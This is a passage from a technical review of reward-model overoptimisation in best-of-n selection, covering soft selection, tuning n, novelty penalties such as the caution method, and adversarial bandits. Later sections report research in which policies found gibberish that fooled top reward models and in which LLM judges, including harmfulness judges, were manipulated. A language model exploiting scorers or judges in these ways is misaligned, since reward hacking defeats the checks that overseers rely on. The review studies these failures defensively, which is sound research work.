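Consider again the reward model that overrates 1% of answers by 1, so that ε² is 0.01. The new average is 0.017 for τ = 1, 0.18 for τ = 0.2 and 0.54 for τ = 0.1. For ordinary best-of-n it is 1, the square of the largest error. A softer choice therefore depends less on the reward model's worst mistakes, and Aminian and colleagues found in theory and experiments that it helps most when the reward model is poor. But a smaller upper bound on regret does not prove that a rule performs better, and for small n the limit √(n × ε²) already restricts the harm that a few extreme errors can do to best-of-n.

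*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) adds two more settings: the base model's sampling temperature and the weights of the reward models in an ensemble. Calibrating the ensemble weights reduced overoptimisation on mathematics and on questions about images, while keeping the benefit of selection.

### Choosing n from judged answers

All these rules have a parameter that depends on how good the reward model is. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose to set it using a sample of answers that have both a score and a known true reward. Their method, HedgeTune, first converts each score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns an answer at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so one sample is enough to estimate the average true reward for every n. The best n is where this average stops rising:

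average of true reward × (1 + n × log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ = 0

over the base model's answers. The factor in brackets is positive for percentiles above exp(−1/n) and negative below. At n = 10 the boundary is at 90.5%, so a slightly larger n shifts probability towards the top 9.5% of answers. This is worthwhile only as long as the answers that gain probability are better than those that lose it.

Suppose that answers between the 50th and 99th percentiles of score are correct and all others are wrong. Accuracy peaks at 93% when n = 6 and falls to 37% by n = 100.

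Khalaf and colleagues justify looking for a single best n with a theorem that, as n grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. If the top 0.01% of answers in the example are also correct, accuracy is 92% at n = 5, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000, so accuracy changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. A developer who cannot be sure of this should plot the estimated average true reward against n instead of solving for one turning point.

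In one simulation, the true reward was set to fall as the score rose within the top 5% of 60,000 answers to one prompt. Soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature then achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n for n of 50 or more. Further experiments used reward models trained in the same way as those of Coste and colleagues. Where overoptimisation occurred, a suitable n or temperature kept the true reward at its peak. Where a reward model was misleading throughout, using the base model without selection worked best.

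Best-of-Poisson draws the number of candidates at random, as 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. If scores are uniformly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-penalized policy with the same average score. It has one parameter, μ, whereas soft best-of-n has two, n and a temperature.

Most of the effort in tuning n goes into judging answers, and a large n requires many judged answers. At n = 100, most winners come from the highest-scoring 1%, and 1,000 judged answers contain only about ten of these. Tuning also produces a single n for all prompts. If the reward model is reliable on algebra and misleading on geometry, that n will be too low for algebra and too high for geometry.

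### Dropping answers that seldom recur

When answers are short enough to repeat, their frequencies in a sample estimate the base model's probabilities. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses these frequencies for mathematics problems. It draws n solutions, groups those with the same final answer, and discards every group that makes up less than a share α of the draws. It then returns the remaining answer with the highest average score, or the top k if the user may submit several answers and needs only one to be right.

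The reasoning follows from the width ε/√p. If an answer's base probability is at least α, its score can be off by at most ε/√α, so the filter removes the answers whose scores could be most wrong. With a suitable α and enough draws, Di and colleagues prove a regret of at most about

(reward error on the correct answer) + √(C × ε² / k)

and that no rule can guarantee substantially less. Here C is 1 divided by the base model's probability of giving the correct answer. Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, has no such guarantee. If the base model prefers a wrong answer, more draws only confirm it, even when a perfect reward model is available to weight the votes.

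On 500 MATH problems with one submission each, best-of-n was right 83.6% of the time and majority voting 86.4%. The new rule scored between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on α. The smallest α tested, 0.003, gave 86.0%. With 500 draws, this threshold removes only answers that came up once, so ignoring those answers accounts for most of the gain over best-of-n. The best result beat majority voting by only five problems, and with ten submissions all the methods scored about 90%. On AIME problems, best-of-n tended to get worse between 100 and 2,000 draws, while the new rule stayed roughly level.

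The filter cannot work for essays or long explanations, which almost never repeat word for word. Even in mathematics, it works only if the correct answer is reasonably common. With α = 0.015 and 500 draws, it discards any answer that appears fewer than eight times, even if that answer is correct.

### When the best answers are rare

*From Curiosity to Caution* makes the same objection to InferenceTimePessimism, arguing that it keeps better answers from being selected if they are slightly unusual. The ArmoRM results support this, as does Hsu and colleagues' finding that a fixed linear rule of this kind stops improving early.

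Suppose the reward model gives 0.1% of the base model's answers a score of 1 and correctly gives the rest 0.5. If the scores of 1 are also correct, best-of-n with 5,000 draws returns one of the top answers 99% of the time. The more cautious rules usually miss them. A 0.01-quantilizer returns one 10% of the time, and InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.01 does so only 5% of the time.

But the top answers could also be worth 0. The reward model would then have an ε of 0.03, and best-of-n would return a worthless answer 99% of the time. The scores and the base model's probabilities are identical in the two cases, so no rule that uses only these can do well in both. Huang and colleagues' lower bound on regret is based on the same difficulty. They acknowledge that their algorithm can be too cautious when the reward model is better than the guarantee assumes. A larger limit helps if the developer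 has reason to trust the highest scores. Otherwise, a rule needs other evidence to tell good rare answers from overrated ones, such as whether the reward model's training data contained anything similar.

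## Penalising answers unfamiliar to the reward model

A reward model is more likely to be wrong about an answer unlike those it was trained on, so a developer can use unfamiliarity as the width in the LCB rule. This width can be large even when every member of an ensemble gives the answer the same high score.

### Why the width should grow with distance

In an earlier example, a reward model trained on answers of length 0.5 overrated an answer of length 2 by 3 points, yet the linear formula gave that answer a width of only 0.04. An ensemble of such models would not help, because they would all extend the same straight line and agree on the wrong score. Neural networks have a similar problem. In *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) train networks to output high uncertainty outside their training data, because the usual Bayesian assumptions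 about a network's weights let it generalise in unforeseen ways there.

A Gaussian process gives high uncertainty far from the data without such training. It is a probability distribution over possible reward functions in which similar answers tend to have similar rewards. Suppose that rewards have a standard deviation of 1 before any data arrive, and that ratings contain no noise. After one rating, the uncertainty about another answer is

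width = √(1 − k²)

where k, between 0 and 1, is the similarity of the two answers. The width is 0.44 for k = 0.9 and 0.99 for k = 0.1. If similarity falls with distance as exp(−distance²/2), the answer of length 2 has a width of 0.95. A penalty weight of about 3.2 would then cancel its 3-point error, compared with 75 for the linear width.

The rating itself does not appear in this formula, or in the general version for many ratings in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The width depends only on where the rated answers lie, so unanimous ratings or scores cannot shrink it. But using the formula requires choosing a measure of similarity, and for texts there is no obvious choice.

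### Random network distillation

One way to avoid choosing a measure is to train a network on familiar inputs and see where its errors are large. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced this method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* to make game-playing agents explore. A target network with fixed random weights turns each game screen into a list of numbers, and a predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has visited. The predictor's error is larger on unfamiliar screens, and the agent earns a bonus equal to that error. With this bonus, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards are rare.

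Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the target, a predictor too limited to reproduce the target, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only a lack of similar examples indicates novelty. A fixed target with the same architecture as the predictor rules out randomness and limited capacity.

Zanger and colleagues proved that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance among separately initialised networks trained on the same inputs, so novelty measured by the error would be the same quantity as disagreement within an ensemble. A target with four outputs gives as much information as an ensemble of five. But the theorem assumes that the ensemble's networks start from independent random weights, while reward models usually start from one pretrained network and can agree even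 on inputs far from their training data. The theorem also does not cover networks of ordinary width.

In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record, researchers have used the prediction error from random network distillation as a penalty instead of a bonus. Early results suggested that the error distinguished familiar from unfamiliar actions too poorly. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, traced the failure to how the networks combined information about states and actions, which kept the agent from finding actions with a low penalty. With a different design, the method did about as well as ensembles. Best-of-n avoids the difficulty of finding low-penalty actions because it only has to compute the penalty for answers that already exist. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration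 with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, found that the bonuses were also inconsistent, and reduced the inconsistency by using many random targets instead of one.

### The caution method

Zhuohao Yu, Steven Wu and Adam Block adapted the idea to best-of-n in *From Curiosity to Caution*. Their method, called caution, replaces the random target with part of the reward model:

1. Freeze the reward model and use the output of its tenth layer as the target features for each prompt and answer.
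2. Have the base model answer a set of training prompts. Nobody needs to judge these answers.
3. Train a small predictor network to reproduce the target features of these answers.
4. For each new candidate, compute the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.
5. Put scores and squared distances on a common scale, subtract λ times the squared distance from the score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

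The penalty takes about as much computation as the score. In the experiments, the score has no influence when λ = 1, which does not fit the formula in step 5. The λ in the results is evidently a mixing weight, so the rule maximises (1 − λ) × score − λ × squared distance. The penalty weight in the usual sense is then λ/(1 − λ).

Yu, Wu and Block used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project (OASST). They trained the predictor on at most 5,000 answers to GSM8K questions, then used it unchanged on the harder mathematics of MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

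| Test set | Best-of-n | Penalty alone | Score and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution nearly eliminated the decline and raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. A developer who can tune n gains 3.3 points. *From Curiosity to Caution* also reports a 15.5% gain, which is the relative increase from best-of-n's final accuracy to caution's peak. The text describes caution's accuracy as rising steadily with n, but the table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

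A second experiment on GSM8K varied λ and compared the reward model's features with those of a random network. The table gives the accuracy at n = 512.

| λ | Equivalent penalty weight | Reward-model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | penalty only | 79.8 | 72.9 |

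The best values of λ, 0.6 and 0.8, penalise unfamiliarity heavily. At λ = 0.8, an answer that is one standard deviation more unfamiliar than another needs a score four standard deviations higher to be selected. Random features reduced the decline slightly but never raised the peak above that of ordinary best-of-n. Zanger and colleagues' theorem assumes a random target, so it supports the version that worked worse.

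Predictors that reproduced the features better did not select better answers. Those with the reward model's full architecture had about half the error of simplified ones, but their accuracy at n = 512 was 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simplified ones. Yu, Wu and Block think the better predictors also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers. Burda and colleagues had considered this danger, since a perfect copy of the target would have no error on any answer. A developer therefore needs to choose a predictor by testing it on judged answers rather than by its training loss. A simplified predictor may also have large errors on familiar answers whose features are hard to reproduce.

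### What the penalty rewards

A width is supposed to measure how far off a score might be, not how good the answer is. Using the penalty alone means choosing the candidate with the smallest width, whatever its score. This should improve on a random draw only if familiar answers also tend to be better, yet it did so on all three test sets. Every rule returns the only candidate at n = 1, so peak accuracy over n is at least the base model's accuracy. The penalty alone peaked above the base model's accuracy by 2.0 points on GSM8K, 2.1 on MATH-500 and 5.6 on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it also accounted for 8.8 of the 9.6 points that caution gained at n = 512.

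Yu, Wu and Block explain that the reward model is unreliable on harder questions, so including its score does harm. That would explain why the penalty alone beat the combination on the two unfamiliar test sets, but not why it beat a random draw. It probably beat a random draw because it favoured answers in the requested format. The prompt asked for the final number after four hash signs, and most of the base model's answers complied, so an answer without them looked unfamiliar.

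Their examples fit this explanation. For a question about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the hash signs first among 1,000 candidates, and caution moved it down to 996th. For a question about a pet shop, caution moved a short, correct answer with the hash signs from 976th to first. Yu, Wu and Block also note that most answers to easier problems contain the right result, and that the penalty filters out those in the wrong format. Format may also explain the 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard. Many of its questions offer only a few options, so guessing would score much higher than 1.7% if the answers were in a form the grader accepted.

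It would be useful to compare caution with ordinary best-of-n after discarding every candidate in the wrong format, a filter that requires no predictor. Yu, Wu and Block instead compared caution with soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and the chi-squared penalty behind InferenceTimePessimism. Caution was the most resistant to overoptimisation, and combining it with these methods worked about as well as caution alone.

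### A theorem about a simpler case

Yu, Wu and Block prove that caution can outperform best-of-n in a linear model. Each answer is a list of normally distributed features, some familiar and some unfamiliar. The true reward depends only on the familiar features. The reward model weights these correctly but also gives weight to the unfamiliar ones, which are irrelevant. The width is the size of an answer's unfamiliar part.

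In the first section's example, the true reward and the error from one unfamiliar feature each have a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 candidates, best-of-n achieves a true reward of 2.3, while the best candidate averages 3.2. A cautious rule subtracts the size of the error from each score. This exactly corrects overrated answers and doubles the error of underrated ones, so the rule effectively chooses the best of the 500 or so answers that were not underrated, for a true reward of at least 3.0. In general, the cautious rule's shortfall from the best candidate stays below a fixed limit as n grows, while the shortfall of best-of-n keeps increasing.

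However, the true reward of best-of-n never declines in this model. It always reaches the same share of the possible true reward, here 71%, so the theorem does not cover the overoptimisation that caution is meant to prevent. The theorem also uses a random target and the unsquared error, unlike the method in the experiments.

A more serious gap is that the theorem assumes the predictor's training data contain only familiar features, while the candidates also contain unfamiliar ones. In practice, both the training answers and the candidates come from the base model. A linear predictor trained on such answers would also learn the misleading features and reproduce them perfectly. The width would then be zero for every candidate, and caution would reduce to ordinary best-of-n.

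### From prediction error to a confidence bound

Squaring the width can be justified in another way. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution for an answer's reward. An imaginary adversary may replace it with a worse one but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The worst case, including this payment, is

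−β × log(average of exp(−reward / β))

For a normal distribution, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If the distribution consists of an ensemble's scores, it approaches their mean as β grows and their minimum as β approaches zero. The derivation justifies subtracting a squared width if that square is the variance of the reward. Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate it uses, which has to be calibrated.

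Caution's squared distance has no such calibration. It measures how badly the predictor reproduces the reward model's features, and a feature can be hard to predict without affecting the score. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes the error in the original method as an unnormalised distance in a learned space, with no clear relation to the number of past visits. The same objection applies to Caution, so its penalised score is not a confidence bound, and no value of λ guarantees that the true reward lies above that score 95% of the time. A developer can still use the score to select answers and tune λ on a small set of checked answers, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* does for the weights in its ensemble.

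### Similarity to the other candidates

A simpler measure of familiarity compares each candidate with the others for the same prompt. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, return the answer with the highest value of

score + β × average similarity to the n candidates

Subtracting β times the average dissimilarity gives the same ranking, so the method has the form of an LCB rule with dissimilarity as the width. It is ordinary best-of-n at β = 0 and becomes minimum Bayes risk decoding when β is very large. Minimum Bayes risk decoding is a method from machine translation that returns the candidate most similar, on average, to the others.

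Jinnai and colleagues measure the similarity of two texts by using a network to turn each into a vector, called an embedding, and taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Penalising answers by their probability under the base model instead did not improve on best-of-n in most cases. They point out that "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as entirely different answers when probabilities are used, although their embeddings are close together.

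The experiments used up to 128 answers per prompt, on general instructions and on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The three reward models were weak, with average rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with the gold model on the general instructions. The rule beat both best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk decoding in most settings. Its β needed tuning for each reward model, but tuning it on ten development prompts was enough to beat best-of-n. For the OASST reward model, the chosen β was 20 on all three sets of prompts, the largest value tried, so a stronger preference for typical answers might have done better.

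A candidate's average cosine similarity to all n candidates can be computed without comparing every pair. Once each vector is scaled to length 1, the average is the dot product of the candidate's vector with the mean of all n vectors, so the total computation is proportional to n. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls comparing every candidate with every other, which takes n² comparisons, impractical for even moderate n. With cosine similarity, even comparing all pairs of 768-number embeddings at n = 512 would take only about 200 million multiplications, fewer than a 3-billion-parameter model needs to generate one word. The quadratic number of comparisons matters only if a network has to process each pair of texts together.

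An answer similar to most other candidates can still be wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 candidates make the same mistake and 30 are correct, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.5 between the groups. A wrong answer then has an average similarity of 0.78 and a correct one 0.62. A correct answer wins only if its score is more than 0.16β points higher than a wrong answer's, which is 0.08 points at β = 0.5 but 3.2 points at β = 20.

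### When unusual answers are better

The benefit of penalising unfamiliar answers depends on whether wrong answers are unfamiliar more often than correct ones. Suppose the base model answers 80% of easy questions correctly, and that 5% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones are unfamiliar. Familiar answers are then right 83% of the time and unfamiliar ones 50%. On hard questions, suppose the model is right only 10% of the time, and half of its correct answers are unfamiliar because they use an uncommon method. If 20% of its wrong answers are still unfamiliar, familiar answers are right 6% of the time and unfamiliar ones 22%, so avoiding unfamiliar answers would discard the better group.

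A familiar answer can also be overrated. If 8% of the base model's answers are lists, a predictor trained on 5,000 answers will be trained on about 400 lists and learn to reproduce their features. The penalty on lists will then be small even if the reward model, or every member of an ensemble, greatly overrates them. The penalty can therefore counter errors shared by the whole ensemble on rare kinds of answer, but not on common ones.

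For rare answers, caution does not fully solve the problem that limits InferenceTimePessimism. If one answer in 1,000 gets an exceptionally high score, the predictor will train on about five such answers, and their features may remain unfamiliar whether the score is right or wrong. The penalty would then make both excellent and overrated answers less likely to be chosen. A rare answer can avoid the penalty only if its features resemble those of common answers. Yu, Wu and Block use the base model's answers as a substitute for the reward model's training data, and suggest that reusing the reward model's training prompts would be ideal.

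The method's value for stronger reward models is also uncertain. Two newer reward models, with roughly 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, also overoptimised on GSM8K and did worse than the OASST model that Yu, Wu and Block focused on. No one seems to have published a replication with a much stronger model. The results could differ there, because a penalty weight of 4 leaves the reward score little influence, and a more accurate score is more useful.

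## When answers are produced to please the scorer

Most guarantees for best-of-n assume that nobody has trained the base model on the reward model's scores. Developers often break this assumption by using the same reward model to train a language model and to choose among its answers. People who know that a model will grade their text may also write it to suit the grader.

### Three kinds of pressure

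When the base model is fixed, the reward model's mistakes don't affect which answers it writes. Best-of-n can only select a misjudged answer if one happens to be among the n draws. Intervals that cover all n random draws at once remain valid, and the limit on the winner's error is n times the average error, which is small.

Training the language model on the same reward model removes this independence. Suppose again that every answer has a true reward of 0 and the reward model overrates 1% of the base model's answers by 1, so that ε is 0.1. Best-of-4 then returns an overrated answer 4% of the time. If a developer first trains the language model on these scores with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.25, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(score / β). Overrated answers then make up 36% of the output, ε rises to 0.6, and best-of-4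 returns an overrated answer 83% of the time. Best-of-4 still makes no answer more than four times as likely as it is under the trained model, but overrated answers are now common even before selection.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived an exact formula for the true reward lost by training on an imperfect reward model instead of a perfect one. Each answer's error enters the formula as exp(error / β), so they conclude that the loss grows exponentially as errors get larger or the penalty strength, β, gets smaller. For an error of 1, this factor is 55 at β = 0.25 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. If rewards are bounded, the growth must level off. In the example, overrated answers already make up 99.6% of the output at β = 0.1.

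A developer can repair part of the damage by having people judge a sample of the trained model's answers, then using their judgments to re-estimate ε and recalibrate the intervals. This works because the model is a fixed source of answers again once training stops.

When a person writes answers to get a high score, no base probability limits how often a particular text appears, nobody else knows how many drafts the writer discarded, and the writer can change approach after every recalibration. Guarantees that average over a fixed distribution of answers, including those of conformal intervals, therefore no longer apply. The confidence ellipsoid for linear reward models still gives a guarantee, but only with a very large penalty weight and only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the model's features.

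### The penalised score as a target

Once a developer subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, selection acts on the penalised score, including any errors in the penalty. If ensemble members' scores are normally distributed, the measured standard deviation is typically off by 46% of its true value with three members, 34% with five and 23% with ten. Answers whose standard deviation is underestimated by chance receive too small a penalty, which makes them more likely to be selected.

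Suppose true rewards and the five ensemble members' independent errors all have a standard deviation of 1. Every answer then has the same true spread, so a penalty based on that spread would never change which answer is chosen. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's measured disagreement averages about two thirds of the true spread when λ = 1 and about half when λ = 2. The winner's true reward falls from 3.0 without a penalty to about 2.9 with λ = 1 and 2.6 with λ = 2.

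Random candidates benefit from errors in the confidence width only by luck, but training can teach a model to exploit them. A language model trained to maximise the ensemble's mean score minus a multiple of its disagreement does best by producing answers that all members overrate equally. This fits Coste and colleagues' finding that ensemble penalties reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. After a model has been trained to produce answers with low disagreement, low disagreement is therefore weak evidence of quality. A penalty on unfamiliar answers has the same weakness, because a model can avoid it by putting bad content in a familiar form.

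### Rigged payouts and random choice

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a casino whose owner sets what each slot machine pays in each round, from 0 to 1. If the gambler follows a deterministic rule that the owner knows, the owner can predict each choice. When the gambler is about to play machine 1, the owner makes machine 2 pay 1 and the others pay 0. In every other round, machine 1 pays 1 and the others pay 0. After N rounds the gambler has won nothing, while one of those two machines would have paid at least N/2 if played every round.

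The LCB rule is deterministic, as are the greedy and optimistic rules. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) points out that the upper-confidence-bound rule's guarantee against random noise does not carry over to an opponent, because the rule is deterministic. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an opponent can make any deterministic rule incur the maximum loss in every round, even if always choosing one of the K options would have led to at most 1/K of the total loss.

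A gambler can restore a guarantee by choosing at random. The Exp3 algorithm draws each machine with a probability that falls as its estimated losses grow. An owner who must set the payouts before the draw cannot know which machine the gambler will play. If the owner fixes all payouts in advance, the expected regret against the best single machine is at most √(2NK ln K) for K machines and N rounds. With ten machines and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 679, while a deterministic rule has a regret of at least 5,000 on its worst sequence of payouts.

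But Exp3 needs to see a payout after every round, while best-of-n makes one choice per prompt and never learns that choice's true reward. *Best of both worlds* (2026) covers a closer case, in which the gambler explores for a while and then picks one machine. Rules that drop weak machines early do well against random noise but can fail against an opponent. Pulling every machine equally often is safer but can be much less efficient when the noise is random.

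The argument for random choice only partly applies to best-of-n. If a manipulated text gets the highest penalised score, a deterministic rule returns it every time, while a random choice among the top ten returns it one time in ten. But if the writer can submit ten such texts, the random choice always returns one of them. Randomness therefore protects the user only if something limits how many candidates one writer can supply. It also lowers the expected score when none of the candidates is manipulated.

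A KL penalty leads to random choice by another route. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising the average score minus β times the KL divergence is the same as preparing for an imaginary adversary who may lower some scores. The adversary's reductions must satisfy

average of exp(reduction / β) over the base model's answers ≤ 1

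With β = 0.1, the adversary can take at most 0.46 points off any given 1% of the answers, and at most 1.38 off one in a million. The rule therefore allows for larger errors on answers that the base model seldom gives than on common ones. The guarantee fails if the actual errors exceed these limits.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, applied this result to choosing among 128 answers. With five different reward models, the random rule beat ordinary best-of-n on only 4.7% to 28% of general instructions (50% would be a tie). They suspect that the real reward errors exceeded the theorem's limits, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the rule should turn into best-of-n as β approaches 0, and they tested values down to 0.0001. At that value, with one of the reward models, a deterministic version of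 the same penalty won 47.7% of comparisons, while the random rule won 12.6% at best. The low figures may therefore be due more to the implementation than to the idea. A second random rule, based on the assumption that similar texts have similar errors, roughly tied with best-of-n.

### How easily scorers are misled

Deliberate search can produce much higher scores than random sampling. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 reward-model test. It gave GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts an average score of 17.5 and random strings an average of −3.4, and no random string beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring gibberish, using only the scores as feedback. In two versions of the experiment, 97.6% and 100% of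 the resulting texts outscored GPT-5's answers, with averages of 33.6 and 43.8. A related reward model built on a Qwen network scored the gibberish above GPT-5's answers 97.9% and 92.9% of the time.

Random strings score low, so strangeness alone does not fool these reward models. Best-of-n with a fixed base model would almost never produce the texts that do fool them, so those texts matter little for its ordinary use. They matter much more for open submissions and for training without a KL penalty, which is how Zhang and colleagues ran their search. A penalty on unfamiliar answers should catch gibberish easily, but they did not test one, and a search against the penalised score might find less obvious failures.

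Many developers use a general language model as the judge instead of a trained reward model. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) notes that earlier benchmarks measured how well such judges agree with people or recognise correct answers, but not how well they resist deliberate manipulation. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes tests of 15 kinds of manipulation and seven defences on 12 models. Judges were vulnerable across many types of task, and a combination of manipulations succeeded every time against three small open models. Changing only the wording of the judge's instructions could change its robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

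Judges of harmfulness have a similar problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared their verdicts with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that accuracy often fell close to chance on text produced by attacks on a model's safety training. Many attacks looked more successful than they were because they misled the judge without producing anything harmful. Researchers who pick the attack with the highest judged success rate face the same optimizer's curse as users of best-of-n.

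Asking a judge the same question repeatedly does not show how easily it can be manipulated. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), judges gave consistent verdicts when asked again but often reversed them when someone challenged the verdict in conversation, especially with a claim of authority. A confidence width based on the spread of repeated verdicts would be small for these judges, even though a determined writer could easily get them to reverse their verdicts.

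### Retraining on the answers that fool the reward model

Disagreement between reward models can also help find and correct a reward model's mistakes. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored above average and a second scored low. They kept answers on which the two models disagreed far more than usual. Each became the rejected answer in a new training pair, with an ordinary, well-scored answer as the preferred one, so nobody had to label the pairs. After adding about 1,000 pairs to the original comparisons, they retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the search.

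They tried the search on three leading reward models and asked human annotators and two language models to judge the results. The table shows how often the judge rated the reward model's preferred answer as the worse one.

| Reward model | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
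| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Annotators judged that training a language model well past its best point produced such failures only 18% to 24% of the time. Many were crude, such as missing punctuation or a passage of nonsense in a long answer. The 24% in the table suggests that the search fooled one of the judges too.

In a separate test with a gold reward model, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers found by the search. The near-zero correlation for ordinary answers helps explain why a disagreement penalty adds so little to best-of-n with a fixed base model. Very high disagreement is a useful warning, but only for the kind of answer the search was looking for. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any answer that both reward models overrate.

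With the retrained reward models, reinforcement learning kept improving the language model for two to three times as many steps. In the test with a gold reward model, the highest reward rose only slightly, and the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. The method also did at least as well in this test as training on an ensemble's mean or on its mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Including the search, the process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the new examples were too alike.

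After two rounds, the search no longer found successful answers. That shows resistance to this particular search, which was limited to text a language model would write and to answers a second reward model disliked. Nobody seems to have tried the gibberish search on these retrained models.

### Fresh data or a fixed penalty

If retraining corrects the errors that selection exposes, a developer might do better to keep collecting new comparisons than to refine the penalty. New comparisons are most informative when they use answers from the model being optimized. In the example with β = 0.25, about ten of every 1,000 answers from the original base model are overrated, compared with about 360 of every 1,000 from the trained model. Judgements from outside the ensemble can also correct errors that all its members share.

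Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the reward model over four rounds. In each round, the latest language model answered 1,000 instructions and a gold reward model compared the answers. The researchers then trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters and used it for reinforcement learning. When they trained only on the first round's data, the gold reward eventually fell below zero. Training on all the data collected so far worked best, partly because there was more of it. Training on only the latest round's data prevented the collapse even though the amount of data stayed the same, so fresh data also helped.

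Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did not significantly improve on using the newest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, using either the average or the minimum score did much better and came close to the results of training on all the data. Further rounds helped less after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Starting each round from the original language model was the safest choice, because models that had overoptimised were hard to recover.

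These results favour fresh data over combining old reward models, but Wolf and colleagues did not test a penalty on the standard deviation or variance. Their labels also came from the gold model that measured success, so the labels in every round were correct by that measure. Human annotators with a consistent bias, such as a liking for flattery, would repeat it in every round.

For best-of-n with a fixed base model, the equivalent would be to have people compare the winners with other candidates and retrain the reward model on their judgements. The correction should last longer than it does in reinforcement learning because the base model's answers do not change in response, although the new reward model will select different winners and may overrate some of them. Where reliable judgements are affordable, this seems a better use of effort than tuning λ. Writers who adapt to the scorer can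 change their approach after each update. Until the next update, the developer has to rely on penalties, limits on submissions and checks that do not use the reward model.
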